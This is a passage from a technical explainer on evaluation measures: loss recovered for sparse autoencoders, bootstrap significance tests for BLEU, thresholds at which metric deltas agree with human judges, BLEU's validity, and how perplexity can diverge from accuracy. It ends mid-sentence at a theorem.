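The compute figures are so much lower because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In this example, ten times the compute removes only about a sixth of the loss above E, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. For the same reason, a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute could still be quite capable, so the 10% doesn't mean that the altered GPT-4 kept only a tenth of its abilities.

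The conversion assumes that the smaller models were about as good as their compute allowed. If they were worse, the curve will be too high and the altered model will look better than it is. The conversion also requires all the losses to come from the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length. Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens in all their experiments, and they acknowledge that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

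The exact value of E matters less if the series includes models near the compute in question. Setting E to 1.5 and b to 0.15 changes the answer for a loss of 2.2 only from 10% to 11%, because the two curves nearly coincide over that range.

The hardest assumption to check is that models with equal loss have the same capabilities. The claim described in the first section was about models trained on the same data, and it doesn't obviously extend to a large model with an imperfect copy of one layer. The altered GPT-4 might still know rare facts that a smaller model with the same loss never learned, and fail at things the smaller model does easily.

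Both figures correctly describe the same rise in loss. The 98.2% compares the altered GPT-4 with a broken one, and the 10% compares it with a working model trained with less compute. The first is good evidence that the reconstruction carries most of what the last layers need to predict text at all. The second matters more for explaining what GPT-4 can do that weaker models can't, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) lists it among the method's limitations.

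### Other faulty reference points

Many papers also report explained variance, which measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. The floor is the error from always guessing the average activations, and the ceiling is a perfect match.

Using the average as the floor can inflate scores even more than using zeroed activity. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba in which a few enormous values put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Guessing the average does badly mainly because it misses that direction, so an autoencoder that reproduces it gets a nearly perfect score whatever else it misses. Their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Only about 0.1% of the total variance lies outside that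 direction, and a third of that is roughly the 0.04% left unexplained.

A stricter floor is an autoencoder that can learn very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained versions with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. They report explained variance of 0.79 for these baselines and 0.85 for fully trained autoencoders. With 0.79 as the floor, full training covers only 29% of the distance to 1.

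The ceiling can also fail, because the original model's loss isn't the lowest possible and a substitute can beat it. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder that works, for each token, on the layer that matters most for the prediction. Its reconstructions lowered the loss of a small Llama model by 0.20 nats, so the share recovered was 1.03.

With ScopeSAE, the altered model's output probabilities had a divergence of 495 from the original model's, compared with 109 for a standard autoencoder, which raised the loss by 0.10. When Zeng and colleagues retrained part of ScopeSAE to match the original outputs, the divergence fell to 98 and the share recovered was 0.99.

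Zeng and colleagues argue that ScopeSAE improves predictions by discarding activity that doesn't help with them, and their experiments give some support to this. But a researcher studying why the original model makes a mistake needs a substitute that makes the same mistake, and reproducing mistakes does not raise the loss recovered score.

### Measures in evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations don't all use the same measure, but loss recovered against zeroed activity is still common despite the objection from Gao and colleagues. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it among eight metrics, and *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also use it.

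The papers on two large public collections of autoencoders instead report the raw rise in loss, next to a measure of variance. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's collection, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Alibaba. Delisle and Tan also measure the raw rise, and Zeng and colleagues report both the raw rise and the share recovered. Few researchers seem to have adopted the compute equivalent, perhaps because few outside the large companies have a suitable series of models.

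When scores are close to the ceiling, the share recovered makes real differences look tiny. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in the training budget raised loss recovered from 0.984 to 0.989 for one type of autoencoder on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The gain is half a percentage point, but the unrecovered share fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, or by almost a third.

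The raw rise in loss does not depend on how badly the model does with a layer zeroed, so a very poor baseline cannot make the result look better. A rise of 0.2 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.22 in any model. The raw rise can also show differences that explained variance misses. McDougall and colleagues found that autoencoders on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than autoencoders on the outputs of single components, although both left about the same share of variance unexplained.

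The drawback is that the reader has to decide whether 0.2 nats is a lot. Papers can make this easier by reporting all three losses (2.0, 2.2 and 12) rather than only the 98%. Readers can then calculate the rise and the percentage themselves, and can replace the 12 with a floor they consider fairer.

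## How large a difference between two scores must be

If one translation system scores 31.0 BLEU and another scores 31.8 on the same test set, the metric delta (the difference between their scores) is 0.8. A reader may want to know whether the second system would still score higher on other sentences, whether people would prefer its translations, and whether the improvement matters for the system's task. These questions need different evidence, and a delta that is large enough for one can be far too small for another.

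### Sampling noise and the paired bootstrap

A test set is a sample of the sentences a system might have to translate, and a different sample would give a different score. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured this with 30,000 sentences from the European Parliament. His Spanish–English system scored 28.9 on the whole set, but its scores on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences ranged from 21 to 37. When he spread each sample of 300 across the whole text, the range narrowed to between 27 and 31. Neighbouring sentences often share a topic and style, so they tend to be easy or hard together.

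Testing two systems on the same sentences removes much of this noise, because a hard sentence lowers both scores. Koehn compared the Spanish system with a Danish–English one that translated the same content and scored 26.9 on the whole set. The Spanish system scored higher in 99 of the 100 spread-out samples.

Most researchers have only one test set. Koehn's method, paired bootstrap resampling, treats that set as a stand-in for all the sentences it came from:

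1. Both systems translate the same n sentences.
2. A program draws n sentences at random from the set and puts each one back after drawing it, so some sentences occur several times and others not at all.
3. The program computes both systems' BLEU scores on the drawn sentences and records which is higher.
4. It repeats the draw and the comparison, typically 1,000 times.
5. If one system is ahead in at least 95% of the draws, the researcher concludes that it is better, at the 95% level.

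A difference that passes such a test is statistically significant, meaning that luck in the choice of sentences is an unlikely explanation for it. Papers often report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equal. A difference usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Koehn checked the bootstrap on pairs of systems whose difference he knew from the full 30,000 sentences. This table gives the share of smaller test sets on which it correctly identified the better system.

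| Difference on 30,000 sentences | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 BLEU | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 BLEU | 33% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.0 BLEU | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 BLEU | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is rough because it comes from only ten test sets per pair. Wrong conclusions occurred at most 2% of the time in any cell, but missed differences were common. With 300 sentences, the half-point difference went undetected in 87 of 100 test sets. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good, especially on a small test set.

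Another common test, approximate randomization, randomly swaps the two systems' translations of individual sentences and checks how often the scores of the shuffled outputs differ by at least as much as the original scores. According to the blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020), the two tests appear to lead to the same conclusions in machine translation. SacreBLEU has offered both since version 2.0.

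Even a very large difference in BLEU can fail to be statistically significant. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) took a system's Japanese–English output and replaced the last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the bootstrap showed no significant difference. The bootstrap draws n sentences with replacement from a test set of n, so about 37% of draws leave out the altered sentence. In those draws the two outputs are identical, so the original can score higher in only about 63% of draws, well short of the 95% needed for significance. A developer would still want to know about the broken sentence, but one sentence isn't good evidence about how the system handles the rest of the language.

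Resampling sentences measures only how much the score depends on which sentences are in the test. Training the same system again from a different random starting point also changes its score, so comparing a lucky run of a new method with an unlucky run of the baseline can make a useless change look helpful. Researchers can detect this only by training each system several times.

The bootstrap also works for perplexity. The program redraws documents and recomputes both models' average NLL each time. It should draw whole documents, not single tokens, because tokens within a document are related, as Koehn's neighbouring sentences are.

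### Why a larger test set makes a trivial delta significant

Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences. The calculation is simplest for metrics that average sentence scores, as many learned metrics do. If s is the standard deviation of the sentence-by-sentence differences between two systems, the standard error of their delta is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

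For example, take a delta of 0.2 points and an s of 10.

| Sentences | Standard error | p-value for a delta of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.00006 |

The difference between the two scores is equally small in every row. Two different systems almost never have exactly the same true score, so almost any difference becomes statistically significant if the test set has enough sentences.

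In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues show the same effect on real output. They drew test sets of increasing size for three pairs of systems from WMT 2023 and scored them with a learned metric. The score differences fluctuated on test sets of fewer than 500 segments (usually sentences or short passages) but otherwise stayed about the same, while the p-values kept falling as the test sets grew.

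A statistically significant difference in BLEU can also favour the system that human evaluators rank lower. On the Japanese–English test at WMT 2020, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT, a difference that Marie and colleagues found significant. Tohoku-AIP-NTT was barely ahead on chrF, but the human evaluation ranked it first. The significance test is evidence that NiuTrans would keep its BLEU lead on similar sentences, but not that it translates better.

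### How large a delta must be for judges to agree

Kocmi and colleagues wanted to know how far apart two scores must be before human judges reliably prefer the same system as the metric. They used ToShip23, a private collection of human ratings that covers 6,530 pairs of systems, 94 languages and more than ten subject areas. For each pair they compared the sign of the metric delta with the sign of the difference in human scores. The share of pairs in which the signs match is the pairwise accuracy:

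$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs that the metric and the judges order the same way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across all 6,530 pairs, BLEU's accuracy was 70.3%. That average mixes tiny deltas with large ones, so Kocmi and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each size of delta, using a bin of the 300 pairs with the closest deltas. The bin for 1 BLEU covers deltas from about 0.9 to 1.1. Large deltas are rarer, so the bin for 3 BLEU covers a wider range, from about 2.75 to 3.25.

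Accuracy fluctuates from bin to bin. To smooth it, they fitted a curve for each metric:

$$f(\Delta) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 \Delta}}$$

Here Δ is the metric delta, φ₁ is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, and φ₂ controls how quickly it gets there. The fitted curves give these thresholds:

| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
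| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

COMET-22 is a learned metric, a neural model trained on human quality ratings. The table shows its scores multiplied by 100, so a paper that uses the original scale would report the 80% threshold as 0.0056. The team also released a small program on PyPI that converts score differences into estimated accuracies. For a gain of 1.00 BLEU, it gives an accuracy of about 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

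The published thresholds imply that BLEU's agreement with human judges levels off at about 88%, so even when the BLEU gap is very large, the judges would prefer the lower-scoring system in about one pair in eight. The unsmoothed data support this, because agreement stays below 90% even at a difference of 6 BLEU points.

The curve is less reliable for small and medium score differences. At a difference of zero, the formula always gives an accuracy of half φ₁, or about 44% for BLEU, when it should give 50%. This is why the full table lists 0.27 BLEU as the threshold for a coin toss. The unsmoothed data reach 80% accuracy only at about 3.5 BLEU, compared with 2.34 on the curve. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the shape of the curve by eye. The 80% threshold for BLEU is better read as somewhere between 2 and 3.5 than as exactly 2.34.

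### Successive versions and unrelated systems

The thresholds also average over two kinds of pair in ToShip23: successive versions of one team's system, and systems that different teams built independently. The fitted curve gives 77% agreement for a gain of 2 BLEU, but the rates in the first section were about 90% for successive versions and 55% for unrelated systems.

A likely reason is that successive versions of a system translate most sentences in similar words, so a change in overlap with the reference comes mainly from sentences that became better or worse. Unrelated systems differ in style throughout, and style alone can change BLEU substantially, as the test with paraphrased German references showed. CometKiwi, a learned metric that compares the translation with the source sentence and uses no reference, was much less sensitive to whether the systems were related.

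Kocmi and colleagues' advice never to use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems is sound for gaps of one or two points, the size that papers often report, but goes a little too far as a general rule. They report that BLEU ordered 81.5% of 249 system pairs from WMT 2023 as the judges did, although different teams had built those systems. Many of the pairs were probably far apart in quality, which makes them easy to order.

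### Limits of the thresholds

ToShip23 is proprietary, so outside researchers can't check the ratings or refit the curves. But Kocmi and colleagues tested the thresholds on 1,414 system pairs from the public WMT data for 2022 and 2023. Higher estimated accuracies generally went with higher real ones, but COMET-22 was more accurate than estimated, and an older version of COMET that uses no reference was much less accurate than estimated. Kocmi and colleagues therefore claim only that a COMET-22 gain of 0.56 is about as trustworthy as a gain of 2.34 BLEU, not that it will agree with judges 80% of the time everywhere.

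Language matters too. Accuracy was similar for translation into and out of English, but chrF behaved differently on pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

The thresholds may also be too low for newer systems. BLEU agreed with the judges on 73.9% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and on 61.3% of those from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems may be closer in quality, but the subject areas and the rating method also changed, so the cause is unclear. Almost none of the systems were large language models, which many people now use for translation.

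Kocmi and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether a one-point difference in BLEU means the same at every score level. If the brevity penalty stays the same, the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions must rise by 5% to go from 20 to 21 BLEU, but by only 1.7% to go from 60 to 61. We can't tell from this study whether judges would notice both gains equally often.

### Why 0.9 and 2.34 can both be thresholds for BLEU

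The organisers of the WMT metrics task publish much lower thresholds for BLEU. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) ran bootstrap tests on every pair of systems in three translation directions. They then fitted a rising step function (an isotonic regression) to predict how likely a difference of a given size is to be significant. For an 80% chance of significance, the BLEU difference had to be 0.97 for English–German, 0.93 for English–Spanish and 0.89 for Japanese–Chinese. This matches *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022), in which every BLEU difference above 0.9 was significant.

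In a separate analysis, Freitag and colleagues asked how large the difference between two metric scores must be for an 80% chance that the human scores differ significantly. The human scores came from professional translators and trained raters, who marked and weighted the errors in each translation. The table compares both results with the ToShip23 thresholds.

| What has an 80% chance of being true | BLEU delta | COMET-22 delta (× 100) |
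|---|---|---|
| The metric delta is significant (WMT24) | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Judges prefer the system with the higher score (ToShip23) | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| Human scores differ significantly (WMT24) | 1.4 to 11 | 1.7 to 2.1 |

The 0.9 threshold reflects sampling noise, so it depends on the size of the test set. The WMT24 sets had 721 segments for Japanese–Chinese and 997 for the other two directions. Four times as many segments of the same kind would halve the noise and lower the threshold to about 0.45. The 2.34 threshold reflects whether people agree with BLEU, and a larger test set would not make BLEU a better guide to quality.

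A gain of 1 BLEU on a WMT24 test set is probably statistically significant, but the ToShip23 curve gives only a 64% chance that judges would prefer the higher-scoring system. For COMET-22, the thresholds for significance and human preference nearly coincide at the size of the WMT24 test sets, but a much larger set would separate them.

The thresholds for a significant difference in human ratings are the hardest to meet because the ratings are noisy too, and the difference between two systems' ratings has to exceed that noise. The English–Spanish threshold of 11 BLEU is unreliable. When Freitag and colleagues left out one system at a time and predicted its results from the others, the precision of the BLEU predictions ranged from 0% to 100%.

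*Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) applied the same approach to WMT data from 2019 to 2022. The chance that two systems' human scores differed significantly was 56% when their BLEU scores differed by 2 points, 70% at 5 points and 91% at 10. Kocmi and colleagues object that this analysis doesn't penalise cases in which the judges preferred the system with the lower BLEU score, so the percentages may overstate how well BLEU agrees with human judgement.

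The BLEU difference needed for an 80% chance also varied widely:

| Data | BLEU difference needed |
|---|---|
| All target languages | 5.5 |
| Into English | 8.0 |
| Into a group of 12 languages including German, Czech and Russian | 3.6 |
| News texts, 2022 | 10 |
| Online shopping texts, 2022 | 23 |
| Ratings based on marked errors instead of overall scores | 12.9 |

These results undermine the common rule that people will notice a gain of 2 BLEU. Lo and colleagues suggest that the rule may have come from Koehn's 2004 paper, where he concluded that 300 sentences were enough to identify the better system if the true difference was at least 2 or 3 points. But Koehn used no human judges, and was testing whether BLEU favors the same system on a small test set as on a large one.

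### Whether a delta matters in use

A score difference can be statistically significant and agree with human judges but still be too small to matter. A half-point gain may not justify a system that costs ten times as much to run. A tiny difference can also hide a serious error. If a system drops the word "not" from one sentence in a thousand, its BLEU score will hardly change, but a hospital could not use it for medication instructions.

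No general table can supply this threshold, because it depends on the costs and benefits of a particular use. Researchers can decide before the test what the smallest worthwhile difference is, and then choose a test set large enough to detect it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends this for studies that compare systems, with the number of cases based on a clinically important difference. For a metric that averages sentence scores, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level requires about

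$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

sentences. With an s of 10, as in the earlier example, that is about 780 sentences for a difference of 1 point, 3,100 for half a point and 19,500 for 0.2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of sentences.

δ is hard to choose. The healthcare primer notes that acceptable thresholds for many metrics are still unsettled. A translation agency could avoid this problem by timing its editors as they correct a sample of each system's output. The difference in editing time would be more useful to the agency than the difference in BLEU, and it would show how many minutes of editing a BLEU point corresponds to on that kind of text.

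### How often papers test their deltas

Marie and colleagues read 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and recorded how each one compared its systems. Significance tests were most common in 2011, when 65% of papers used them, and became much rarer after 2016. According to the summary of the survey in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), under 30% of papers in recent years used significance tests and under 10% confirmed their gains with human judgements. Over the whole period, 74.3% of the papers used BLEU with no other metric or human evaluation.

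Before 2015, papers rarely included a rival system's score copied from an earlier publication, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% did. Researchers can't run a paired test against a copied score because they don't have the rival system's translations. The score may also come from different software or training data. When Marie and colleagues trained English–German systems, reducing the maximum length of training sentences from 120 tokens to 60 lowered BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Researchers rarely mention this kind of filtering, although its effect here was larger than most of the gains they report.

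In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had all five problems: they used only BLEU, copied scores, ran no significance test, did not use SacreBLEU, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

A newer count suggests little improvement in the use of statistical tests. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, examined 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them and COMET in 10.4%. At least 40 papers, about 12%, used bootstrap tests. That figure leaves out other kinds of test, so it doesn't prove that testing became even rarer.

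Cavalin and colleagues also argue that researchers should average sentence scores instead of pooling n-gram counts across a test set, partly because averages are easier to test. Their evidence for the statistical part is doubtful. Across 492 system outputs, they report a mean of 0.29 for ordinary pooled BLEU and 0.43 for the average of 1,000 bootstrap scores. Resampling the same sentences should give scores centred close to the original score, so a gap this large points to a fault in the calculation.

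Papers outside translation often omit significance tests too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that papers on language models usually print the best result in bold without necessarily testing whether it is significant. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audits 27 papers on one recent class of models and reports that 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. *evalci* (2026) introduces free software that calculates both from the item-by-item results that evaluation programs already save.

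A paper can also state which score differences it has not tested for significance. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a test of Swiss legal translation, gives bootstrapped standard errors for its scores and states that "outperforms" describes only the observed scores unless the text explicitly reports a significance test.

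## When a better score does not mean a better system

Suppose a new translation system beats a well-tuned rival on BLEU by a margin too large to be luck, and both systems were trained on the same data and scored with the same software. The new system's translations may still be no better. That depends on the metric's validity, which is how closely a score tracks the quality people take it to measure.

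Even with a fair baseline, a significant difference in scores can't show that the metric is valid, because the scores come from that metric. A researcher could score translations by how often they contain the letter "e", tune the baseline carefully, and still get a highly significant difference that has nothing to do with quality.

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares BLEU to surrogate endpoints in medicine. Doctors may judge an AIDS drug by how much virus it leaves in the blood, which is easier to measure than whether patients live longer or better lives. This makes sense only if other studies have shown that the amount of virus predicts those outcomes. BLEU needs the same kind of evidence from validation studies, in which researchers score several systems with both BLEU and a direct evaluation, such as human ratings, and calculate how closely the two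 agree.

### Many translations with one BLEU score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argue that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their first argument follows from the formula alone. BLEU counts a matching n-gram wherever it occurs in the sentence, so stretches of matching text can change places without lowering the score.

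The mistranslation "the cat sat on the hat today" has one long matching stretch, "the cat sat on the", followed by "hat" and "today". Those three pieces can go in any of six orders. "Today hat the cat sat on the" therefore still scores 64.3 (ignoring letter case). In general, an output of k tokens with b matching 2-grams breaks into k − b pieces, so it has at least

$$(k-b)!$$

arrangements that score no lower than the original.

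Callison-Burch and colleagues apply this to a sentence from a 2005 NIST evaluation. A system's output began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". The output had 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and 10 of its 2-grams matched one of four references. That leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Every version has a BLEU score of at least 41.8, which falls in the band Google's table describes as "high quality translations".

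Some longer sentences from one of the top-scoring systems could be reordered in more than 10⁷³ ways without lowering the BLEU score. Words that match none of the references can also be replaced without lowering it. "When" and "taken" are two such words, and Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would score just as well.

The count falls as an output gets closer to a reference, because the output has fewer breaks between matching stretches. Real systems also don't shuffle their phrases at random. The argument proves that BLEU can't guarantee agreement with human judges, but it doesn't show how often the two disagree about actual systems.

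### Two cases in which judges disagreed with BLEU

In the same 2005 evaluation, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth of seven on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare its translation of one sentence with that of the system ranked second on BLEU. In the reference translation, Kharazi, an Iranian official, will boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq.

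| | Second on BLEU | Sixth on BLEU, first with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 27 | 24 |
| Matching 2-grams | 20 | 19 |
| Matching 3-grams | 15 | 15 |
| Matching 4-grams | 10 | 12 |
| Two judges' scores for meaning (out of 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Two judges' scores for fluency (out of 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

The two translations have similar numbers of matches, but only the second conveys that Kharazi will stay away. It uses "will not attend" for the reference's "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and BLEU counts neither as a match.

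English speakers who knew no Arabic helped produce the winning entry by choosing between alternative machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from automatic systems, all of them statistical systems that assemble a translation from short phrases, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the judges' scores for meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when the human-aided entry was excluded.

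People edited the human-aided entry to make it better, so a valid metric should have reflected the improvement, even if the entry has no place in a test of machine translation.

The second case compares only machine translation systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on 1/64 of the available French–English data, so that its BLEU score was just above that of Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran's quality.

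Callison-Burch and colleagues recommend BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but advise against using it to compare very different designs. The much larger ToShip23 data support this advice, since BLEU agreed with judges far more often on successive versions of a system than on unrelated systems.

### Correlations with human ratings

Reiter's review gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. It uses the thresholds of a German institute that assesses medical treatments, which counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as too weak for one measure to stand in for another. The correlations were mostly medium or high only when BLEU was used to score whole machine translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts, and for systems that generate text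 for other purposes, such as describing data, whether researchers scored whole systems or single texts.

Few of these studies compared BLEU with outcomes that matter to users. Reiter found one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and its correlations were all low or negative. None of the studies measured the effect on real users outside an experiment.

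Even for translation systems, the correlation between BLEU scores and human judgments was hard to predict. WMT reported it every year for news translation between German and English, and the results varied widely.

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

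(The figures up to 2013 are rank correlations, and the later ones are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line.)

Reiter concludes that BLEU is good enough for developers to weed out bad ideas but shouldn't be the main evidence in a paper that claims a method works. A researcher with new systems can't know in advance whether the year will turn out like 2009 or 2013.

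Even a high correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings can mislead. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows that one or two very bad systems can produce most of it. Suppose the BLEU scores of ten systems are completely unrelated to their human ratings. If an eleventh system is ten standard deviations below the others' average on both measures, the Pearson correlation for all eleven is 0.90, even though BLEU is no help in ranking the other ten.

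Mathur and colleagues identified such outliers by measuring how far each system's human score was from the median, relative to the typical distance. They removed systems beyond a fixed limit. They used only human scores, because removing systems on which the metric and the judges disagreed would have hidden the metric's errors. The table shows some results for WMT 2019 systems.

| Direction | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
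|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source sentence, is close to the made-up example because its correlation of 0.92 depended entirely on two outliers among 22 systems. The Gujarati row shows the opposite effect. Most metrics scored a poor system too high, and removing that system raised the correlation. Outliers may also have raised some of the high correlations in Reiter's review, since most of the studies came before this analysis.

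Researchers usually want to compare two systems of similar quality, and outliers are irrelevant to that comparison. Across 1,362 pairs of systems, more than half of the statistically significant BLEU gains of up to 3 points were between systems that judges could not reliably tell apart. Checking a second metric offered less protection than one might expect, because when Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics, including a learned one, over half of the wrong decisions based on any one metric were common to all five.

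Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, found that metrics judged single sentences less reliably when the translation was bad, because bad translations contain more kinds of error and have fewer matches with the reference. Many researchers had assumed the opposite, since a good translation can differ from the reference and still be right. Metrics were also more reliable on neural systems than on the older statistical ones. The cases from 2006 are therefore good evidence that BLEU can fail, but weaker evidence of how often it fails now.

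### A test on Esperanto

A small recent study shows how much BLEU's agreement with people can still vary. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) had three systems translate 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. One person per direction picked the best and worst of the three translations of each sentence. The researchers then checked, for every pair of translations of the same sentence, whether each metric ranked the two in the same order as the person.

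| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

(chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts words, and MetricX is a learned metric, like COMET.)

Two sentences per direction were removed because of ties, leaving 294 pairs in each direction. Random guessing would usually agree with the person on 44% to 56% of them, so BLEU's 52.2% in one direction is indistinguishable from guessing. Its 66.8% in the other direction is clearly better than chance.

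Esperanto builds words by adding prefixes and endings to a root, and BLEU penalizes wrong endings heavily, as the Turkish example showed. This may explain part of the difference between directions. But a different person judged each direction, and both judges co-wrote the paper, so the difference could also come from the judges.

The percentages are for single sentences, where Reiter had already found BLEU weak. For whole systems, the metrics gave broadly similar results, and the family of models that scored best also produced the translation the judges picked as best about half the time. The study is evidence against using BLEU to choose between two translations of one sentence, but it covers only three systems, too few to test how well BLEU ranks systems.

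### Perplexity rewards well-judged confidence

Perplexity has a different weakness, because it depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this with a deliberately simple model. It answers questions that have two possible answers, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. The other answer gets 1 − c. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, then

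$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -a\ln c \;-\; (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Suppose two models answer questions that have two possible answers, and each model gives its chosen answer the same probability every time. The first model is right on 80% of the questions and gives its choice a probability of 0.80. Its right answers contribute 0.179 to the average negative log-likelihood and its wrong answers contribute 0.322, which gives a perplexity of 1.65. The second model is right on 90% of the questions and gives its choice a probability of 0.999. Its contributions are 0.001 and 0.691, and its perplexity is 2.00. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but its perplexity is about the same as that of a model that always gives both answers a probability of one half.

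| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 2.00 |

A model with a confidence of 0.999 would have to be right 92.8% of the time to match the perplexity of the 80% model. Too little confidence also raises perplexity, as the first row shows. A developer who chose by perplexity would prefer the 80% model to a 90% model whose confidence was too high or too low.

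Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the model. If they use only its chosen answer, accuracy is the measure that matters, and choosing by perplexity gives them the wrong system. If they use the probabilities, for example to decide which answers a person should check, a model that assigns 99.9% probability to its answers but gets one in ten wrong is dangerous, and its high perplexity correctly reflects that.

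A tester can also separate the two qualities by adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. A temperature of about 3.14 would lower the last model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.90 and its perplexity from 2.00 to 1.38. But the tester needs questions with known answers to find the right temperature, and a temperature that works for familiar questions may not work for unfamiliar ones.

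Veličković and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar input by training a small Transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 digits. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and compared each version's perplexity with its F1 score, a measure of correctness.

On new strings of familiar length, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so versions with lower perplexity were almost always more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on these long strings was one of the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest perplexity on them would have rejected it.

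The experiment used one small model on one task, which the researchers chose because its rule is simple but hard for Transformers to apply to longer strings. It shows that the relationship can reverse, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. It also suggests that a perplexity ranking is less reliable when the test material is unlike the training data.

### Wrong copies with almost perfect perplexity

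Veličković and colleagues also prove that a wrong output can have a perplexity close to 1. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. The theorem assumes that:

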